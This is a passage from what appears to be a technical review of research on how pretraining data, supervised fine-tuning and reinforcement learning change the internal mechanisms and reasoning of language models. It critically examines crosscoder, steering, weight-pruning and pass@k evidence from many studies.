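| Training | Successful pairs |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.26% |
| Without the early passages | 3.39% |
| With unrelated facts in the second stage | 1.41% |
| With only one instruction practised per fact | 3.18% |
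| Ordinary text instead of the last two stages | 0.99% |

The complete sequence did best, but it succeeded on only 5% of the pairs, whereas picking between the two answers at random would succeed on 25%. This means the model usually gave the same answer whatever the instruction was, so it had hardly learned to choose between the passage and its memory. Including the early passages produced 36 more successful pairs out of 1,920, based on one training run of each kind.

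The reported losses are another reason for caution about the early passages. The paper gives nine average losses for the model trained on those passages first and nine for the model that wasn't, all to six decimal places. The two values in each pair differ by a round number. For example, 4.426465 and 4.346465 differ by exactly 0.08, as do 3.050034 and 2.970034. Separately trained models would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. Without an explanation or a replication, the 350M result is poor evidence that the order of the data matters.

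### Curated data at the end of pretraining

Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through mid-training, when its developers switched to curated data. The model had read about 4 trillion tokens of general text, and two versions of it then read about 51 billion tokens of curated data each. Its accuracy rose sharply:

| Task | Before curated data | After curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
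| Easier school science questions | 27% | 60% |
| Multiple-choice questions about a colour named in the prompt | 38% | 98% |

The researchers suggest that the curated data resembled the tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The developers also lowered the learning rate over the same period. A lower learning rate makes smaller changes to the weights and often improves a model even when the data stays the same. Separating the two effects would require lowering the learning rate while continuing to train on the general text.

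Even if the curated data caused the improvement, they may have made a weak existing mechanism for addition more reliable rather than created a new one. Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, because removing a weak mechanism from a model that gets only 2% of sums right could barely lower its accuracy.

The name task with Mary and John, which the model could already do, gives better evidence of an internal change. Up to the end of training on general text, ablating the model's circuit for this task removed 50% to 70% of its accuracy beyond the loss from ablating random components. After training on the curated data, the figure was only 9% to 13%. The model may have started to use other components or spread the task over more of them. But the figure would also fall if random ablations became more harmful, even if the circuit stayed the same. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 attention heads and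 feed-forward layers, so removing even a few at random can do serious damage.

### When the data change and the circuit stays

Training on new data doesn't always reorganise a model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied a 124-million-parameter model trained first on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then on another collection, OpenWebText. Xu looked for induction heads using sequences of random tokens in which one token appeared twice. A head counted as part of the circuit if it gave the token after the earlier occurrence at least 50 times the attention it would get from an even spread, which is about 20% of the head's attention in a 256-token sequence.

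Five heads met this standard at the end of training on FineWeb, and the same five met it at the end of training on OpenWebText. Between those two points, their attention to the right token stayed roughly constant, and no other head met the standard.

Xu acknowledges that the test was mild. Both collections consist of English web pages, the second phase lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens, and the model was already well trained when the data changed. Induction is also useful for almost any text, so switching to similar text is unlikely to make a model lose it. Training for longer on computer code or another language would be more informative. The comparison also relied on attention patterns, which show that the heads still attended to the same positions but not that the model depended on those heads as much as before.

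The result is compatible with the changes other researchers have seen during training. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, some heads replaced others while the overall procedure stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found that none of the heads that were most important for matching early in training were still among the top eight at the end. Xu's model had finished this early period before it encountered the new text.

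The data also may not determine which heads perform a task, even when those heads are stable. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on the same kind of data, changing the random seed. The data was children's stories containing sentences such as "The secret code is" followed by a code word, and later a question asking for the code. All six models learned to retrieve it, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads in each.

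In one model, ablating four important heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer had no effect. In a second model, the method picked out heads in the last two layers. Ablating those cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, but ablating the four first-layer heads identified in the first model cut it to 25%, so the two models had more in common than the method's results showed. When the code was further away and the text contained distractions, the second model reached 66% accuracy, compared with 33% for the first. The same kind of data had produced retrieval in both models, but through different circuits.

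## Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change different things?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) probably do change different things, at least as developers usually apply them. In most comparisons, SFT changes a model's activations and weights more than RL does. The reason is harder to identify, because the two methods use different training signals and, in practice, also different training text and step sizes.

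### Copying a solution or repeating a success

In SFT, the model receives a problem x with a worked solution y, and training makes each token of the solution more probable given the ones before it:

SFT loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every token counts, including those that only reflect the writer's style. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts and a checker looks only at the final answers. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem:

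advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable.

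*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) uses an earlier derivation to put supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in the same form. SFT is equivalent to RL that rewards only the given solution and multiplies that reward by 1/P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y for problem x. If the model would write a solution once in 1,000 attempts, RL can reinforce it only when it turns up, whereas SFT multiplies its effect by 1,000, which cancels out its rarity. SFT can therefore move a model towards text it would hardly ever write, while RL learns from what the model already produces.

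### The same problems, two results

Shi, Han and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied convergence between models) trained the same base models in both ways. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used about 47,000 mathematics problems and two base models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for the final answer. They then tested the models on mathematics and on other subjects (scores in percent):

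| Model | MATH500 (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but only RL did little harm to the other scores. The gap between SFT and RL on CommonsenseQA has a different cause in each model. The 4B base model scored about 20%, which is the level of guessing on a test with five options, so it had no measurable ability for SFT to damage. The gap arose because RL raised the score. In the 7B model, SFT lowered the score by 47.5 points and RL lowered it by 1.5. On the three other non-mathematical tests, the gap between SFT and RL was at most 6.4 points.

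Oddly, training on mathematics raised the 4B base model's score on common-sense questions from chance to 50.5%. It may have known many of the answers but been bad at choosing among labelled options, in which case RL taught it something about the test format. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Its models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned Tic-Tac-Toe much better through GRPO than through SFT. But after tracking the models' features through training, the researchers attributed the improvement to better use of features of the prompt rather than to strategic reasoning.

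### One dictionary for three models

To compare the models' internals, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on activations from the middle layer. They began with pairs, one crosscoder for the base and SFT models and another for the base and RL models. But features from separately trained crosscoders don't reliably match, so they also trained one crosscoder on all three models at once. Each feature then has one activation and three decoder vectors, and its Model Attribution Score for the SFT model is:

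MAS(SFT) = ‖d_SFT‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_SFT‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a decoder vector. The scores for the base and RL models are calculated the same way, and the three scores add up to 1. A feature that contributes equally to all three models scores ⅓ for each. A feature whose decoder vectors have size 6 for the SFT model and size 2 for each of the other two scores 0.6 for SFT and 0.2 for each of the others.

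With both SFT and RL, most features in the paired crosscoders were about equally strong in the base model and the trained model. SFT produced many more exceptions than RL. Some features were found almost only in the SFT model, and others had almost disappeared from it. RL produced few of either kind. The three-model crosscoder showed the same difference, as did paired crosscoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from another developer.

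Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces many new features. However, their crosscoders use the L1 penalty described earlier, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. A feature that SFT only strengthened could therefore look new.

The contrast between SFT and RL probably holds despite this objection, because the researchers applied the same penalty to both. But the crosscoders' training text may have made SFT features easier to find. Half of that text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and it is probably closer to the solutions the SFT model learned to imitate than to the RL model's own writing.

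How these changes develop during training is less certain. Shi and colleagues saved each model five times during training, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint together with the base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to the checkpoint. Many of the same features stayed on the SFT list from early on, whereas consecutive RL lists shared almost no features until near the end. The researchers infer that SFT settles quickly on a fixed set of features while RL keeps reorganising them.

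Random variation between crosscoders could be a simpler explanation for the RL lists. Few features were specific to the RL model, so the top 50 would mostly be features that barely differed from the base model's, and small random differences could reorder them completely. The lists also come from five separate dictionaries, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched features between them. One could settle this by training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint with different random seeds and measuring how much their lists overlap.

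### Disabling and amplifying features

Shi and colleagues next looked for features behind RL's success outside mathematics. For each of five non-mathematical tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They compared feature activations in the two models at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the differences:

score of feature k = average of (activation in RL model − activation in base model)

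They kept the features whose score was more than 20% of the highest score on that test, and then only those that qualified on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Finally, they set these features to zero in the RL model, or to a high fixed value in the base model, and measured accuracy on the same selected questions. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

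| Test | Features disabled in RL model | Features amplified in base model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 |

The researchers call these "generalization-controlling features" and conclude that the base model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't normally activate it. The selection of questions makes this conclusion look better supported than it is. The RL model had answered all of them correctly and the base model had answered all of them wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. On a four-option test, a model that switched from its wrong answer to one of the other three at random would be right 33% of the time. The base model's gains on OpenBookQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge were between 33 and 38 points.

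A random disturbance probably wouldn't change every answer, so the features may still do something more specific. Amplifying them in Qwen2.5-7B raised its SciQ score by 55.6 points, which is more than random switching could explain. The effects also appeared on two tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features. However, one of these was PIQA, which has only two options, so switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. The experiment also lacks a control that amplifies or disables the same number of randomly chosen features. Since all the tests are multiple choice, features that help with all of them could help select an option and have little to do with reasoning.

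### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

A different approach is to try to reproduce what training added. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) do this with a method they call constructive model diffing. They separate reasoning mechanisms, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts, from the heuristics that determine when to use each one. They then combine the base model's mechanisms with the reasoning model's heuristics and test how well they perform together.

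The researchers first build a list of mechanisms. The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions from many subjects, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence it writes. They train a sparse autoencoder on these averages, with a dictionary of only 5 to 15 features in the versions they selected. At most three features can be active in a sentence, so each has to cover a broad kind of step. Another language model reads the sentences that activate each feature most and names the feature, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps".

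A dictionary this small is much more stable than the large ones described earlier. Across five random seeds, 93% of one model's features matched on average. A person independently named the same model's 15 features, and those names agreed fully with the automatic ones for eight features and partly for six.

Second, the researchers find a steering vector for each category in the base model. They have the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and note every place where it would have written a different next token. The sparse autoencoder assigns each of these places to a category c, and the researchers fit a vector v_c that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token:

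h′ = h + α(h, c) v_c

A small extra network, trained at the same time, sets the strength α from the base model's activation h. The base model's weights stay fixed.

Third, they run the two models together as a hybrid. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, the matching vector steers the base model, and the hybrid writes what the steered base model predicts. The score is the share of the improvement that the hybrid reproduces:

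gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The study covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, whose developers applied RL directly to base models. Four others learned by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had SFT and then RL. The cleanest comparison is between three models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH500 were:

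| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL models and an average of about 8% for the four distilled pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, which matches their table only if the average includes QwQ-32B. The difference from RL is large either way, and the researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

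### What the hybrid can and can't establish

The high recovery for RL is fairly good evidence that the base model already contained much of what it needed. The 5 to 15 vectors added in a hybrid, applied to about 5% to 12% of tokens, have little room to store the answers to mathematics problems. The controls also support this. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B on two of the problem sets. Steering with a randomly chosen category lowered recovery to 20% to 28%, and replacing the fitted vectors with random ones of the same length made both hybrids worse than their base models.

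However, the hybrid relies on the reasoning model more than the phrase "learn when" suggests. It runs the reasoning model at every token to detect when the base model is about to depart from what the reasoning model would write. In a control that steered at random places instead, recovery fell to 28% for ORZ-32B and below zero for ORZ-1.5B. Knowing where to steer was therefore an important part of the hybrid's success, and that information came from a complete reasoning model working on the problem rather than a simple rule about when to check a result.

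Some of the recovered gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The researchers told the reasoning model to work step by step but gave the base model only the bare question, to avoid prompting it to reason. Part of the gap could therefore come from the prompt, and a steering vector could recover that part just by getting the base model to lay out its steps. In the smallest RL pair, about 30% of the steering went to a category for announcing the answer. Giving the base model the same instruction would show how much of the gap the prompt doesn't explain. The larger hybrids also did much better on the easy problems. ORZ-32B's hybrid recovered 94% of the gap on school mathematics but only about half on the hardest-to-match set, so it still lacks a good deal of what RL added.

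The low recovery for distilled models is weaker evidence, because the method could have failed for many reasons. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation changed. In one distilled pair, two categories, restating the problem and making comments such as "let me think", accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500. A hybrid steered mostly toward restating the problem would do badly even if the base model could carry out every other step. Venhoff and colleagues also report that the vectors for RL models were better than those for distilled models at making the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens on held-out problems. They treat this as a second, independent finding, but the hybrids use the same vectors, so poor vectors for distilled models would produce both results.

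The distilled and ORZ models differ in more than their training method. The distilled models imitate DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with its own style, while the ORZ models learn from their own attempts. Different teams trained the two families on different problems. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models also started from different bases, since the distilled one came from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics. The 32B models share a base model, but the other differences remain.

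### What happens to the weights

Weight changes offer a check that doesn't depend on crosscoders or steering vectors. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with SFT and with RL, then randomly cancelled part of the total change in the weights. If θ₀ holds the original weights and Δθ the change from training, the pruned model has:

θ = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δθ

The mask m contains a 1 or a 0 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a weight with a 0 returns to its original value. Cancelling half of the changes lowered the RL model's average score on six tests from 35.5% to 29.9%, but the SFT model's only from 29.3% to 28.4%. Cancelling a tenth of the SFT model's changes raised its score slightly. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped a random half of each gradient during training, which lowered the RL model's final score by 4.2 points and the SFT model's by 0.7.

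They describe SFT updates as redundant and RL updates as parsimonious. Since they used the same learning rate for both in these experiments, a difference in step size can't easily explain the result. But the pruning test can be interpreted in more than one way. Cancelling a random half of the changes to a large weight matrix roughly halves the strength of the whole change and adds some noise. SFT may therefore have spread the model's new abilities over many weights, or it may have changed the weights more than necessary.

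Other measurements suggest that RL leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for RL and 85% to 95% for SFT. This fits the pruning results, because random pruning does more damage when training has changed few weights.

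Some of this sparsity may come from rounding. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format whose possible values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a smaller change to such a weight can be lost to rounding. RL runs typically use a very low learning rate, which makes small changes more common. Yuan and colleagues also report that SFT changed the weights more than RL in every layer, but they appear to have used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT in that comparison. Their optimiser rescales gradients so that the learning rate largely determines the size of each step. They say the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates.

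Both the weight comparisons and the crosscoder results indicate that SFT usually changes more than RL. This doesn't show that SFT creates new mechanisms while RL reuses old ones, because the number of changed weights doesn't reliably indicate what the changes do. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights RL changed were spread over nearly every matrix, and that the change to each matrix was almost full-rank, meaning it wasn't confined to a few directions. RL's small set of changes could therefore, in principle, alter a great deal. SFT could also change most of the weights slightly without changing what an existing circuit does.

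### The method or the material?

Several studies have found that SFT reuses existing mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and other work in which it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities. It also cites a study in which both SFT and preference training made models better at relying on a given text, largely by using mechanisms they already had. According to *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), earlier interpretability research suggests the same about reasoning fine-tuning in general. These results count against the idea that SFT always creates new mechanisms, but they don't rule out new mechanisms in distilled models.

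What a model learns from SFT depends a lot on the training examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained only on the shortest correct path to a solution didn't learn to backtrack, while models trained with RL did. The SFT result is unsurprising because a shortest path contains no mistakes to recover from. The survey also cites evidence that models trained on written reasoning can combine simple skills to solve problems they haven't seen. *Capsule Lens* (2026) likewise notes that whether the popular summary "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" holds depends on conditions including the data, the optimisation settings and the starting model's ability.

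Shi and colleagues' experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the training method. The two methods shared a base model and a set of problems, but only the SFT model trained on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and its learning rate was 0.00005, 50 times the rate for RL. Either difference could produce more specialised features and more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also argues that RL preserves circuits better than SFT, but notes that GRPO relies partly on conservative learning rates to limit how far the model drifts.

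SFT and RL can also differ in how much feedback they give on intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how a one-layer transformer learns functions such as parity, which is whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is odd or even. The model writes out intermediate results and combines them two at a time. If RL rewards each correct step, the model learns the whole chain at once. The same happens with SFT if the model is always given the correct earlier steps during training (teacher forcing). If the model has to continue from its own earlier steps instead, SFT teaches the chain one step at a time, because later steps get useful feedback only after the earlier ones are right. When RL rewards only the final answer, the model struggles to learn parity.

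The order of learning in this model therefore depends on the feedback each step receives, not simply on whether the method is SFT or RL. Lyu and colleagues warn against attributing a difference to the method without checking the feedback. The proof concerns a tiny network with a built-in prior about which tokens matter, so it doesn't show how Qwen will behave. But feedback also differed in Shi and colleagues' work, where the SFT model received a target for every token and the RL model received one reward per attempt. This could be part of the reason the two models' features followed different time courses.

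A fairer test would fine-tune the base model on its own successful attempts and compare it with the RL model once both had improved equally on the training task. Neither model would then be learning from another model's text. If the fine-tuned model still developed many more specialised features, the training signal would be a likely cause. If the difference mostly disappeared, it would have come from imitating another model.

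## Can reinforcement learning create reasoning that the base model lacked?

Researchers disagree, partly about what should count as new. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so some think RL only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues give this view some support. Steering a base model closed about 76% of the gap to its RL-trained version, compared with 11% for distilled models. Others think RL can lead a model to solutions it would practically never have written before, if training runs for long enough or uses well-chosen problems.

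### Counting attempts

Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

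C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Take two invented problems. A base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL it solves A in 80% of attempts but never solves B. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
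| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, RL seems to have made the model much better. With 256, it seems to have taken an ability away.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On mathematics problems, they compared Llama and Qwen base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL. The RL versions did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

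Yue and colleagues also examined accuracy problem by problem, because an average can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. They report that RL raised accuracy on problems the base model could already solve but didn't make new ones solvable. The base models also gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote. They conclude that current RL methods don't add fundamentally new reasoning, whereas distillation can.

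### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model's guesses aren't random, but partial reasoning that narrows the answer to a few dozen numbers would make a lucky hit even more likely. Large values of k therefore favour a model that guesses widely.

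Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. On AIME, the count was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. They also found the same crossover on programming tasks, where a program must pass a series of tests, which it can hardly do by luck.

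Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They use a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by an RL recipe called DAPO, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. The RL model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had also tested a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, and found that its base model overtook it as k increased when only answers counted.

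Lucky guesses may not explain the whole difference, because the hand check and CoT-Pass@K both count a problem as solved if at least one attempt is sound. But the hand check covered few competition problems, and CoT-Pass@K depends on how well a model spots errors in long arguments. Wen and colleagues also checked the model's judgments by hand.

They also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β, sound attempts get a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. For example, suppose 20% of attempts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26, and its standard deviation is about 0.44. The average advantage is (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about 1.46, for sound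 attempts and about −0.36 for unsound ones.

This explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how it could arise in a model that never produces any. The result also holds on average, and the reward can't distinguish between the individual attempts being averaged. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from experiments that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a reader can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

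### Problems that give no reward

A model learns nothing from RL on a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a central obstacle, because the problems that most need new reasoning provide no training signal. Any new ability has to come from training on problems the model sometimes solves.

One proposal is to train for longer on more varied problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suggests that earlier experiments often used a single subject and stopped before the model had properly explored. Wen and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that RL improved pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on a benchmark of recent programming problems.

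Another possibility is that RL improves small steps until the model can combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve builds complex lines of reasoning that were absent from the base model. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 36% of the time. The ability would seem new even though the model could sometimes do every step before, because a realistic number of attempts would not have revealed it.

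The best way to test this is with invented skills, since nobody can fully check what a base model learned from web text. A researcher could make up operations with meaningless names, teach the model each one separately by SFT, and then use RL on problems that combine them. Hu and colleagues review experiments of this kind on synthetic reasoning tasks. Models generalised to problems unlike their training problems when RL followed SFT on the individual skills, but not when it followed SFT on complete solutions. The errors that remained after RL were increasingly in individual skills, which suggests that the models had become better at combining them.

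This is the strongest contrary evidence, because the experimenters controlled what the model knew before RL. It supports the claim that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but it doesn't show RL producing the individual skills. The results also come from tasks designed to have clearly separate components, and a model trained on web text has probably seen many combinations already.

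The evidence on both sides depends on a practical limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so anything an RL model writes is possible for its base model. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would contain the solution given astronomically many attempts, but they defend 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic limits. By their standard, a solution that the base model produces once in a million attempts counts as new when the RL model finds it, even though RL may only have made familiar steps more reliable.

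### A few borrowed words

If RL only made likely solutions more likely, sharpening the base model's probabilities might give the same result without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. The method raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also left more AIME responses unfinished, 22.4% compared with 12.2%, so the sampling procedure may partly explain the lack of a consistent gain there.

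Inserting some of the RL model's tokens worked much better. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the RL model's, the researchers used the RL model's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 10.0% for the base model, 18.4% with the inserted tokens and 19.3% for the RL model, so the inserted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35%.

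These results are about outputs, but they make it less likely that RL had rebuilt the whole problem-solving process. The base model could do most of the work once something else had made a few choices. However, as with the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues, a complete RL model processed the solution at every token to make those choices. The borrowed tokens also changed everything that followed, nearly doubling the length of the responses. Knowing when to check a case or abandon an approach may be a large part of the skill, even though it accounts for little of the text.

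### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Following features through RL is difficult when each checkpoint has its own dictionary, as in the work of Shi and colleagues. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem by training one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together. A feature then has the same direction throughout training, and they can measure how far its average activation moves:

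drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the first

One study followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO, with 13 checkpoints. The paper calls the starting point a base model, though it had already been instruction-tuned. Only about ten of 12,288 features changed substantially, and those changed gradually. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer studied.

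The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Features for connecting text and for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. Du and colleagues conclude that short RL training mainly changes how the model lays out its reasoning.

The dictionary failed to reproduce about 52% of the variation in the activations, so any change in that part would have gone unnoticed. Some concentration in late layers is also expected, because every late activation in the residual stream includes the changes made by earlier layers.

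### Why "80% recovered" is mostly about finding the answer

To test whether the strengthened features matter, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model's activations. They scored the results in three ways. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers inside the markers that the reward required. Lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any format. The format rate is the share of responses that use the markers, whether or not the answer is right.

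| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Format rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

In one case, the starting model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the markers, so its answer counted as wrong under the strict score. The RL model did nearly the same arithmetic and included the markers.

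According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain. The paper doesn't derive this number, and by the strict scores in the table, steering recovered more than the whole gain. Either way, most of the gain comes from a higher format rate and has little to do with solving problems. Du and colleagues show that strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the format rate. For the starting model, this gives 0.275 × 0.092, or 0.025. If RL had changed only the format rate, the product would have risen to 0.147. The small improvement in lenient accuracy brings it to 0.164.

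RL hardly improved reasoning, so there was little improvement for steering to recover. The scores and their margins of error are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which RL would have raised the number of correct answers from 33 to 37, a difference well within the range of chance. The experiment is good evidence that a few directions control the answer format, but it provides very little evidence about whether the starting model contained the reasoning of a stronger one.

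### What longer training added

Du and colleagues found that the apparent plateau in the short run came from a falling learning rate. When they trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 before, and the format rate rose to 0.983. The "before" scores for strict accuracy and format match those of the original model rather than those at the plateau, so the comparison probably covers both the short run and the continuation. On 120 problems, the improvement in lenient accuracy would be 13 more correct answers. This suggests a real gain, but a larger test would have to confirm it.

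The researchers also found a group of features that the model's arithmetic depends on. Ablating them lowered the RL model's lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, whereas ablating a group of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But holding the arithmetic features at a high value in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. These features stayed active as the RL model wrote but faded in the starting model. RL may therefore have trained the model to sustain a computation it could already start, which holding a few features at a fixed value can't reproduce.

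The answer depends heavily on which problems are tested. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, and that the RL model got right. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. But 23.5% of its single attempts already succeeded, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

In the other comparison, the prompt included a few worked examples. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Examples therefore produced most of RL's gain on school problems without further training, but only about a third of its gain on the harder ones.

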